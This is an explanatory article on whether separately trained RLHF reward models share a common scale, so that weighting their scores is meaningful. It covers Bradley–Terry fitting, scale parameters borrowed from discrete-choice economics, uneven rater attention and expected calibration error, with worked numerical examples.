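# Are reward models calibrated well enough across objectives to be weighted against each other in RLHF?

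## What are reward scores and weights, and what could make two scores comparable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict those comparisons by giving each response a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. Developers usually want responses that have several qualities, such as being both helpful and safe, or both accurate and short. A common way to train for several objectives is to fit a separate reward model to each, multiply each score by a weight, and train on the total. The weights are supposed to express how much each objective matters, but they can do so only if a point on one reward model's scale is equivalent to a definite number of points on another's.

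Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, give the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and warns of the legal risks. Another is complete and well organised. Taken purely as a reply to the request, the complete answer is more helpful, while the refusal is plainly safer. Dai and colleagues therefore asked crowdworkers to rank helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and trained one model on each set of rankings. Suppose two such models score the responses as follows (the numbers are invented, and higher is better in both columns):

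| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Complete answer | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

With equal weights, the complete answer wins. If we double every safety score, both models rank the answers as before, but the refusal's total rises to 4.5 and it wins overall. Anyone who adds the scores is therefore assuming that the original safety scores, rather than the doubled ones, are the right ones to add, and that assumption needs a justification.

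### From comparisons to a policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of instructions and good answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model, and update the language model toward higher scores. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system that made this procedure standard, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, comparisons on 33,000 prompts for the second, and another 31,000 prompts for the third. The language model being trained is called the policy, and the version it starts from is the reference policy.

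Turning comparisons into scores requires some assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 and which also serves for ranking sports teams. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

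where $r$ is the score. Put differently, the log-odds of preferring one response equal the difference between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that the better-scoring response wins 73% of the time, and a lead of two points predicts 88%.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

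$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over the data, with $y_c$ the response that the rater chose and $y_r$ the one the rater rejected. If the chosen response leads by two points, the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. A confident mistake costs far more than a confident success saves, so the loss shapes the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order.

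*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives assumptions under which human choices would follow this curve. Each response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility plus a personal bias, and picks whichever response then looks better. The differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a score gap measures how consistently annotators pick the better response despite their biases, which need not match how much its advantage matters. The comparisons also don't determine the scale's zero point, since adding a constant to every score changes no prediction.

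In the final step the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. It keeps the policy from drifting towards odd text that happens to score well. (Many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers now switch the penalty off, as Lambert notes.) The objective has an exact solution, which Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, write as

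$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If one response scores one point higher than another, training multiplies its relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. Stretching the reward scale therefore changes the trained policy, even though it doesn't change which of several responses is picked as best, since that depends only on the order of their scores.

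### The weighted sum

With $K$ objectives, the usual choice for the reward is

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K .$$

*SAW* (2026), which changes the weights during training but otherwise uses a typical formula, describes fixed weights as standard practice. For example, in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) fitted one small reward model to Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons (44,000 examples) and another to its harmlessness comparisons (42,000 examples), then used the plain sum of the two scores as the baseline for their own method. Each model's loss depends only on its own comparisons, so fitting does not tie its scale to the other model's.

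In a weighted sum, if helpfulness falls by one point and safety rises by $w_1/w_2$ points, the total stays the same. The ratio of the weights therefore sets how many points of one score offset a point of the other, even if nobody chose the weights for that purpose. In an example from Wang and colleagues, one response beats a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two properties. Another beats the reference 99% of the time on one property and only 45% of the time on the other. Relative to the reference answers, the Bradley–Terry scores are 2.2 and 2.2 for the first response, and 4.6 and −0.2 for the second. Both total 4.4, so training on the unweighted sum does not change their relative probability. That would be right if a rise from 90% to 99% on one property made up for a fall from 90% to 45% on the other, and anyone who sums the scores is assuming that it does.

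Training algorithms sample responses rather than apply the exact solution directly. For each response they compute an advantage, which measures how much better the response did than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come at each point in a response. The advantage is roughly the reward that arrived minus the reward that the value function predicted. PPO makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely, and it caps the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced, has no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows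 that in a group of two, total rewards of 0 and 1 become advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. The subtraction removes any constant that a reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt, and the division removes the unit of the total. Neither step converts the scores within the total to a common unit, so an objective whose scores spread widely can have a larger effective weight than the developer assigned to it.

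### What people mean by a weight

The most common reading of a weight is the relative importance of its objective. *Meta-Aligner* (2026) defines weights this way, and Liu and colleagues describe using them to encode priorities as common practice. A closely related reading treats the weights as a user's settings. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a single policy receives the weights as an input along with the prompt, so one person can ask for more safety and another for more brevity without retraining. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, and each set represents a user's relative preference over the objectives. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) assumes that the weights are known, while *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) remarks that users seldom state explicit weights once a model is in use.

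Developers also adjust weights until the results look good. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) uses an algorithm to adjust them during training on mathematics problems. The weight on accuracy kept growing, while conciseness ended up with a lower weight because the model learned to be concise quickly. The paper presents these curves as evidence of each objective's relative importance, but explains them by saying that accuracy is harder to learn and needs continued effort. On that explanation, the curves show which objective needed more training, and they could have looked the same for a user who cared more about short answers than correct ones.

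A developer can tune the weight between two reward scores even if the scores aren't comparable. The developer trains policies with several different weights, measures how helpful and safe each policy is, and keeps the best one. Doubling all the safety scores would halve the best safety weight and leave the resulting policy unchanged. But the weight is meaningful only for the reward models it was tuned with, and it may be wrong for their replacements.

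Weights that express relative importance or a user's settings require more comparable scores, because they represent a judgement made before anyone has seen the outcome. A product team might decide that safety matters three times as much as helpfulness and set weights of 0.75 and 0.25, or a user might drag a slider to the middle. They get what they asked for only if points on the two scales compare in the way they had in mind. In the wider literature on multi-objective optimisation, this is called the a priori articulation of preferences, and *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization* (Marler and Arora, 2010) found fundamental deficiencies in using the weighted sum for it.

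People who train language models know that reward scales can differ. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), on training models to answer medical questions, warns that rewards for correctness, safety and compliance are prone to scale mismatch. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, on teaching a model to call software tools, the reward for correct formatting is either 0 or 1 and the reward for a correct call runs from −3 to 3.

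### Shifts and units

Temperature illustrates what can go wrong. Fahrenheit differs from Celsius by a shift, because water freezes at 32 instead of 0, and by a change of unit, because one Celsius degree equals 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees. Suppose one room warms by 5 degrees Celsius, another cools by 8 degrees Fahrenheit, and somebody adds the raw changes to find out whether the house warmed on balance. The sum is −3, which suggests the house cooled. But the second room cooled by only 4.4 degrees Celsius, so the true total is +0.6. The difference in units reversed the answer, while the shift had no effect because a constant drops out of any change.

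The same holds for reward scores. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every safety score doesn't affect it, but multiplying the scores does, as the doubled scores for the serial-killer prompt showed. An added constant does matter if a rule uses a fixed cutoff, such as rejecting every response with a negative safety score.

### Four things "calibrated" can mean

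Researchers use "calibrated" for several properties, which determine different things about a reward model's scale. Calling two reward models well calibrated therefore doesn't by itself show that their scores are comparable.

In statistics and forecasting, calibration usually means probability calibration, the agreement between predicted preference probabilities and observed frequencies. If the helpfulness model scores one response 1.39 points above another, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the higher-scored response an 80% chance of being preferred. Over 100 such pairs, the model is calibrated if raters pick the higher-scored response about 80 times, and overconfident if they pick it 65 times. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a text mainly about image generation, explains in its account of RLHF that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss moves the predicted win probabilities towards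 the human win rates in the data. Doubling all of a calibrated model's scores would make it overconfident, because the same gap would become 2.77 and predict 94%. Probability calibration therefore fixes the unit of the scores, which is the log-odds of a human choice. But raters can agree more about a trivial difference than about an important one. If 95% of them prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, and only 60% prefer the answer without a subtle dosage error, a perfectly calibrated model puts the spelling gap at 2.9 points and the dosage gap at 0.4.

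Quantile calibration scores a response by how it ranks against the reference policy's own responses. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines a response's "calibrated reward" as its expected win rate, according to the reward model, against a given policy's responses to the same prompt, with ties counting half. Matrenok and colleagues call nearly the same quantity the quantile reward. If a new response outscores 85 of 100 responses sampled from the reference policy, it gets 0.85, whether its raw score was 2.1 or 210. Calibrated scores for the reference policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under any reward model, provided that exact ties are rare. A helpfulness score of 0.85 and a safety score of 0.85 then both mean that the reference policy would match or beat the response on that objective about 15% of the time.

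The conversion uses only the order of the scores, so it can be applied just as easily to a reward model whose predicted probabilities are badly wrong. It also discards the size of the differences between scores. If the reference policy's answers to a gardening question are all almost equally harmless, the safest still gets a converted score near 1 and the least safe gets one near 0.

Anchoring a scale's zero gives that point a fixed meaning. Dai and colleagues did this in their safety model, which they call a cost model because higher scores mean more harm. Their crowdworkers labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues then added a term to the Bradley–Terry loss to push responses labelled unsafe above zero and those labelled safe below it, which is equivalent to comparing every response with an imaginary one exactly on the border. A cost of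 0.5 therefore means unsafe and a cost of −0.5 means safe, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry score of 0.5 means nothing by itself. Wang and colleagues instead anchor their scales with a reference response. For harmlessness, they use variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, where a stock refusal would be a poor standard, they use the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores, estimated from 64 samples per prompt.

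A cost model can score responses on the wrong side of its anchor. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports two responses labeled "safe" that the cost model of Dai and colleagues scored at 0.80 and 0.70, on the unsafe side. The paper attributes this to training on comparisons, since even between two harmless responses one must receive the higher cost. That cannot be the whole explanation, because costs of −1 and −3 would satisfy the comparison and leave both responses on the safe side. The paper instead uses a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier trained without comparisons, which scored the same two responses at 0.05 and 0.35, both on the safe side of its threshold.

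Some statistics depend on where a scale places zero. To compare rewards with different numerical scales, *SAW* uses the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and describes it as scale-invariant. Multiplying every score by ten does not change the coefficient, but adding a constant to every score does. Temperatures with a mean of 10 degrees Celsius and a standard deviation of 5 have a coefficient of 0.5, while the same temperatures in Fahrenheit have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 9 and a coefficient of 0.18. The coefficient makes sense for a formatting check that gives 0 or 1, because zero has a fixed meaning there, but for a Bradley–Terry score it depends on an arbitrary constant.

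A justified exchange rate is a reasoned judgement of how much of one objective is worth giving up for a stated amount of another. Suppose the people who run a medical chatbot consult clinicians and conclude that they would accept up to 20 more needless refusals in every 1,000 questions to prevent one dangerous answer. To turn this exchange rate between outcomes into weights, they would still have to find out which score differences correspond to a needless refusal and to a dangerous answer.

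Decision analysis, which helps people choose between options with several merits, ties weights to such judgements by fixing the end points of each scale. In O'Reilly's *Determining Preference Weights*, a textbook excerpt, each measure has a value function that runs from zero for the lowest score to one for the highest, and the weights sum to one. Weights of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on helpfulness then mean that going from the worst safety score to the best is worth one and a half times as much as going from the worst helpfulness score to the best. If the range of safety scores widens, the same weights imply a different trade-off. The definition in *Meta-Aligner* also requires the weights to sum to one, but it sets no end points for the scores.

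Probability calibration, quantile calibration and an anchored zero do not by themselves determine how much of one objective to give up for another. Celsius and Fahrenheit degrees convert by a factor of 1.8 because both scales measure temperature. Helpfulness and safety are more like a room's temperature and humidity. Even with an accurate thermometer and hygrometer, each with a well-understood zero and unit, a person still has to decide how many degrees of warmth to give up for drier air.

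## Does training on pairwise comparisons put separate reward models on a common scale?

Training on pairwise comparisons doesn't put separate reward models on a common scale of value. Each model's zero point is arbitrary. Training does fix the unit, at least in principle, but that unit reflects how consistently raters agree, and they can agree as strongly about a trivial difference between two responses as about a dangerous one.

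### The zero can differ for every prompt

The Bradley–Terry loss depends on the scores only through the gap between two responses to the same prompt. Suppose we add to every score a quantity $f(x)$ that depends on the prompt $x$ but not on the response. The gap becomes

$$\big[r(x,y_c)+f(x)\big]-\big[r(x,y_r)+f(x)\big]=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r),$$

so the loss on every pair stays the same, whatever function $f$ is. One reward model might score two answers to a cooking question at 1 and 3, and two answers to a tax question at 0 and 2. Another might give the cooking answers 101 and 103 and the tax answers −7 and −5. Comparisons between answers to the same question can't favour either model, so a score of 103 on one prompt and −5 on another says nothing about which answer is better.

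In practice a single network scores every prompt, and it will tend to give similar offsets to similar prompts because of how it generalises, but the raters' choices don't guarantee this. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data give no basis for comparing the utility of a poem with that of a program. For a fixed list of items, comparisons determine the scores up to a single constant if chains of comparisons link all the items. Otherwise, each linked group has its own undetermined constant.

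Sun and colleagues propose asking raters to compare answers to different prompts, which would leave a single arbitrary constant for the whole reward model instead of one for each prompt. They note that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't require both answers to share a prompt. They also show that, under some assumptions about how quality varies, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, so raters can label the pairs correctly more easily.

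The arbitrary zero point of each reward model is not a problem for a weighted sum, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not affect training, but the arbitrary unit of each model is harder to dismiss.

### The unit is value divided by noise

Doubling a model's scores changes the probabilities it predicts, so one multiple of the scores fits the observed choices best. We can interpret that multiple with the random utility model, which economists use to study how people choose between options.

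It works like the annotator assumptions of Sun and colleagues, but lets the size of the noise vary. A rater perceives the values $V_1$ and $V_2$ of two responses as $V_i + s\,\varepsilon_i$, where $s$ sets the size of the noise and the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The rater picks the first response when

$$V_1+s\,\varepsilon_1 > V_2+s\,\varepsilon_2, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \varepsilon_2-\varepsilon_1 < \frac{V_1-V_2}{s}.$$

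The difference between two such draws follows the logistic distribution, which gives

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{V_1-V_2}{s}\right).$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score gap equal to the value gap divided by $s$. A reward model that fits the choices perfectly has learned value divided by noise. Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2006) make the same observation about models of travel choice in *Discrete choice models with multiplicative error terms*. An analyst who sets the noise to a standard size estimates $V/s$ instead of $V$. Sun and colleagues remark that the noise constants can be absorbed into the utilities. That is harmless when there is only one constant, but two reward models fitted to two sets of comparisons each absorb their own, so their scores may be on different scales.

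No fit can recover $s$, but a parameter that the data don't identify still exists, as Bierlaire warns students in *Note on the scale parameter*. With unlimited noise, people would choose each option equally often, whatever the values, and the score gap would be zero. As the noise shrank to zero with the values unchanged, the score gap would grow to infinity, because people would come to choose the better option every time.

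Researchers on consumer choice have known about this problem since at least 1993, when Swait and Louviere described it in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*. Two groups can have identical tastes, but if one chooses more erratically, a logit model fitted to its choices will have smaller coefficients. Anyone who compares the raw coefficients will wrongly conclude that the erratic group cares less.

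A marketing paper, *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates*, isolates the effect in a task that doesn't involve taste. One person looked at pairs of coloured boxes thousands of times and clicked the redder one. The computer set the amount of red, so any mistake was the viewer's. In the first experiment, the viewer got 9% of the pairs wrong. The coefficient on redness in the fitted model depends on the spread of such mistakes, so somebody with sharper eyes would have produced a larger coefficient from the same colours. According to the paper, this matters only when coefficients are compared across groups, and adding the scores of two reward models makes that kind of comparison.

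Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, give examples of published papers that misread their own estimates in this way, and use data from two choice experiments to show that the reported parameters vary with arbitrary normalisation decisions. More elaborate models do not solve the problem. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, examine models that other researchers had used to separate differences in noise from differences in taste, and conclude that none of them does so. A person whose coefficients are all large may care more about everything in the model, or may be less swayed by things outside it.

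There is one case in which the noise cancels. Fosgerau and Bierlaire use surveys in which Danish travellers chose between routes that differed in price, travel time, number of changes and so on. Noise divides the coefficient on time and the coefficient on price by the same $s$, so the ratio of the two is free of it, and the ratio says how much money a traveller would pay to save a minute. The trick works because each traveller faced both attributes in one choice. For two separately trained reward models, the weighted sum is

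$$w_h r_h+w_s r_s=\frac{w_h}{s_h}V_h+\frac{w_s}{s_s}V_s$$

plus a constant for the prompt, where the subscripts stand for helpfulness and safety. If raters judge safety with twice as much noise as helpfulness, equal weights count a unit of safety value half as much as a unit of helpfulness value. And even this assumes that we already know what a unit of value is for both objectives.

### Two 90-to-10 splits

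Suppose 100 raters compare two answers that differ only in formatting. One has a tidy table where the other has a cramped paragraph, and 90 raters prefer the table. Another 100 raters compare two answers about household cleaners, one of which leaves out the warning that two of the products give off a toxic gas when mixed. Again 90 prefer the better answer. A formatting model and a safety model that match these frequencies must both put the gap at

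$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}=\ln 9\approx 2.2 .$$

With equal weights, an answer that has the table but lacks the warning ties with one that has the warning but lacks the table. Few people would say the two matter equally. The data also fit if the table is worth 1 unit and the warning 20, provided that the noise is about 0.46 in the formatting comparison and 9.1 in the safety comparison. The noise may arise because a few raters prefer paragraphs to tables, and a few of those who read about the cleaners know no chemistry.

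Asking 10,000 raters instead of 100 would make the estimate of 2.2 more precise but wouldn't resolve the confusion. Better probability calibration wouldn't help either, because both models in the example are already perfectly calibrated.

We can infer the size of the gap only because ten raters chose the other answer. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what different kinds of data can determine about a reward function, even in unlimited quantity. The choices of a judge who never errs reveal only the order of the options, but if the judge errs according to the Bradley–Terry curve at a known noise level, the choices also reveal how far apart the options are, because the error rate falls as the gap widens. Noisy comparisons can therefore be more informative than perfect ones. Skalse and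 colleagues stress that this result relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of error would not have this property. If the noise level is unknown, we can multiply every reward value and the noise level by the same number without changing any choice probability.

The sizes of the gaps also depend on the assumed curve. Sun and colleagues discuss Bradley–Terry alongside an older model by Thurstone, in which the noise is Gaussian. If the difference in noise has a standard deviation of one, Thurstone's model implies a gap of 1.28 for a 90% preference and 2.33 for a 99% preference. Under Bradley–Terry, the gaps are 2.20 and 4.60. Both models reproduce the two percentages exactly, but the second gap is 1.8 times the first under Thurstone's model and 2.1 times the first under Bradley–Terry.

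Small differences in the votes also have large effects on the score when the votes are nearly unanimous. A 99% preference gives a Bradley–Terry gap of 4.6 and a 99.9% preference gives 6.9, although only nine votes in a thousand have changed. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. If an objective's violations are blatant, as safety violations sometimes are, many of its pairs will have nearly unanimous votes and therefore unstable gaps.

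The example assumed that we know the split, but usually we don't. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between the answers of two language models. There, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that if the only label for a pair says that the first response won, a larger gap between the two scores always lowers the loss, so without any restraint the fit would push the gap towards infinity. The gaps stay finite mostly because the neural network is smooth and has to give similar scores to similar responses. The unit of a reward model therefore depends partly on the network and how it was trained, and two reward models can have different units even if their raters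 were equally noisy.

Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the differences between a network's scores converge to the true differences. But the proof takes the Bradley–Terry probabilities as given, and they derive those probabilities by assuming noise of one standard size for every prompt and response. Extending the theorem to two objectives would put both reward models on one scale if raters were equally noisy about both.

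### When raters don't look equally hard

There is some reason to doubt that noise is constant even within a single set of choices. For Danish train, bus and car travellers, Fosgerau and Bierlaire got a much better fit from a model in which the noise grows with the total cost of the journey, so that ten minutes counts for less on a long trip than on a short one. (It didn't always win. In a Swiss study of a proposed high-speed train, it was better in 10 of 16 variants.)

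Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, takes up the same worry for human feedback on AI systems. The starting point is rational inattention, the economic theory that people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of finding out. Raters in this theory maximise their payoff minus a cost for each unit of information they take in. The best strategy makes the log-odds of a choice equal to a built-in leaning plus the payoff difference divided by the cost of information. From this Xing takes a simpler working model:

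$$\text{log-odds}=d+a\,\Delta .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true difference, the one a rater would see after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier $a$ is attention, which has the same role as $1/s$ above. The default $d$ is a pull towards one response regardless of merit, for instance because it came first or has a familiar format. The colour experiment also had a default. Each of the two boxes was the redder one equally often, but the viewer clicked one of them about 60% of the time, possibly because of a dominant eye or an easier mouse movement.

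In this model an even split of votes has two explanations. The two responses may be about equally good, or the difference may be large but hard to see, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. Xing calls these comparisons "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". A Bradley–Terry reward model assigns a small reward gap in both cases. This is a reason to worry about hidden flaws even with a single objective. Having several objectives adds a further problem, because some kinds of flaws are systematically harder to see than others. A wrong dosage, for example, is harder to spot than a missing heading because recognizing it takes a pharmacist or a search.

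If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, a single reward model's scores equal $a$ times the true reward, which changes only the unit and does no harm. Now suppose that raters attend to formatting with $a=2$ and to safety with $a=0.5$ on every pair. Each reward model fits its own comparisons perfectly. But a true difference of one unit becomes two points of formatting score and half a point of safety score, so a developer who adds the two scores gives formatting four times the weight of safety without knowing it.

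A factor of four is plausible, given how much people varied in a laboratory study that Xing reanalyses. In the study, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true differences. The slope relating the true difference to the log-odds of a correct choice ranged from 0.45 for one participant to 2.70 for another, a factor of six. With one step of difference between the bars, the first person would choose correctly 61% of the time and the second 94% of the time. For identical bars, a reward model trained on the second person's choices would give reward differences six times as large as one trained on the first person's. The study tested visual rather than ethical judgment, and pooling raters would average out some of the variation between individuals. But pooling wouldn't remove a difference in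 difficulty between two objectives if all the raters shared it.

When attention varies from pair to pair, the damage can reach the ranking within one objective. Xing gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. B and C might be near copies, except for one glaring error in C, while A is organised so differently that raters find it hard to compare with either. With Xing's scale factor set to 0.4, the numbers are:

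| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

Every majority is right. But a Bradley–Terry model has to give each response a single score, and then the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C must equal those of A over C. Here the first two add up to 2.4 and the third is 0.4. Since no set of scores can match all three, the fit has to compromise. Fix C's score at 0 and call the other two $r_A$ and $r_B$. If the raters see each pair equally often and the log-odds are small, the best compromise satisfies

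$$2r_A-r_B=0.8,\qquad 2r_B-r_A=1.6,$$

which gives $r_A\approx1.07$ and $r_B\approx1.33$. Solving without the small-odds approximation gives 0.98 and 1.11. Either way B comes out ahead of A, even though A is the best response and 60% of raters said so when they compared the two directly. B owes its score to a flaw in C that was easy to see.

More labels of the same kind can't undo this. Xing proves that any assignment of rewards can fit the observed choices, given suitable defaults. Even without defaults, any assignment that ranks each compared pair as the majority did will fit, given suitable attention. In the table, true rewards of 2, 1 and 0 explain the votes, but so do rewards of 100, 1 and 0 if attention to the two pairs involving A was only 0.004. Labels from inattentive raters are also very inefficient. When attention times the true difference is 0.1, raters split 52.5 to 47.5, and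 identifying the better response with at most a 5% risk of error takes at least 324 labels. Halving the attention quadruples that number.

Xing looks for signs of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena votes by testing whether the log-odds around closed loops of comparisons sum to zero, as they must if each language model has a single score. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. No set of scores could represent 4.2% of the voting pattern, compared with the 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone ($p=0.008$). Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the result to $p=0.06$. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts can produce nonzero sums without any inattention. The misfit is only 0.0034 bits per comparison, so a single score per model works quite well for ranking chatbots.

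However, a clean result on this test would not show that two reward models can be meaningfully added. In the case where attention was 2 throughout the formatting data and 0.5 throughout the safety data, the log-odds sum to zero around every loop in both datasets. The test misses the fourfold difference between the datasets because it only detects uneven attention within a single set of comparisons.

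### Is the order of the scores enough?

Sun and colleagues think the Bradley–Terry model is stricter than developers need. They argue that a reward model's purpose is to find good responses, so it only has to learn the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, which can change the scores but not their order. They call this order consistency. It lets them replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time, predicts whether it won its comparison, and uses the log-odds of winning as the score.

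With one objective, the order of the scores is enough for a developer who samples several responses and keeps the best, though the size of the gaps between scores still matters in training with a KL penalty. Order is no longer enough when scores for a second objective are added. Doubling the safety scores for the serial-killer prompt kept their order but changed which response had the higher total. Order alone can decide between two responses only when one is at least as good as the other on every objective, and in those cases no weights are needed.

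Skalse and colleagues treat data as sufficient for a purpose if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. A complete ordering of several responses on one objective is sufficient for picking the best one, since all the reward functions that fit the ordering agree on the winner. Separate comparisons on each objective are not sufficient for choosing by a weighted sum. If we multiply both the safety rewards and the noise in the safety comparisons by ten, we fit the same choices equally well, but the sum may favour a different response.

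Collecting richer judgements about each objective might help fix this. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that if someone chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, we can't tell which preference is stronger. Their method sorts comparisons by some sign of strength, such as how quickly the rater answered, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger score gaps. Because some raters generally answer faster than others, the method can restrict the sorting to comparisons that share a context, such as the same rater. On a dataset with four ratings per comparison, agreement between raters was the most useful sign. Using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 3 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry training. Response times didn't help. Raters' own statements that a preference was "clear" or "slight" improved accuracy by 0.6 points,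 which was not statistically significant.

These gains in predicting preferences don't carry over to adding objectives. Agreement between raters produced the two gaps of 2.2. A rater's statement that a preference is clear comes closer to measuring importance, but a rater can find it clear that a table looks better than a paragraph even when the difference matters little.

Even perfect information about the strength of preferences within each objective would not put separate reward models on a common scale. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a full ranking of preferences by strength determines a utility function only up to a linear transformation, so its zero and unit remain arbitrary. Choices between gambles have the same limit. If someone is indifferent between a middling answer for certain and a coin toss between the best and worst answers, the middling answer's value is halfway between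 theirs. Enough such choices would show the relative spacing of answers on the safety scale, and likewise on the helpfulness scale, but Skalse and colleagues prove that preferences over gambles still leave a positive multiplier undetermined. A separate set of gambles for each objective therefore leaves two unknown multipliers, and their ratio is the exchange rate that the weights were supposed to express. To fix that ratio, somebody has to judge a gain on one objective against a loss on the other, as the Danish travellers did when they paid more for a faster train.

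## How well calibrated are reward models when they are measured?

Probability calibration would fix the unit of each objective's scale, but it can't determine how much of one objective is worth trading for another. Recent reward models are fairly well calibrated on benchmark test pairs. Their predicted probabilities are typically off by 3 to 10 percentage points on average, although researchers got some of the better figures only after correcting the raw scores or selecting models for good calibration. Most of these measurements combine all objectives into one number, and they use fixed test data instead of responses from a policy in training.

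### How researchers compute the error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Start with pairs of responses for which the better one is known. In each pair the reward model favours the response with the higher score, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the score gap into a confidence between 50% and 100%. Sort the pairs into bins by confidence. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the accuracy, which is the share of pairs where the model favoured the right response. The ECE is the average difference, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

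$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big| .$$

Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs and three bins:

| Confidence | Pairs | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 400 | 55% | 54% | 1 |
| 60–80% | 400 | 70% | 65% | 5 |
| 80–100% | 200 | 90% | 78% | 12 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 12 = 4.8 percentage points. This model is overconfident at every confidence level, and most overconfident at the highest. Multiplying all its scores by 0.65 would reduce the ECE to about 1.5 points without changing which response scores higher in any pair.

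Some researchers use a slightly different procedure. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of reward models, counts every pair of responses twice, once in each order, so a 70% prediction for one response also counts as a 30% prediction for the other.

### What a low error leaves open

A reward model can have an ECE of zero even if it can't distinguish better responses from worse ones. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that the first response in each pair wins. When the evaluation includes each pair in both orders, the first response wins exactly half the time, so the prediction is perfectly calibrated.

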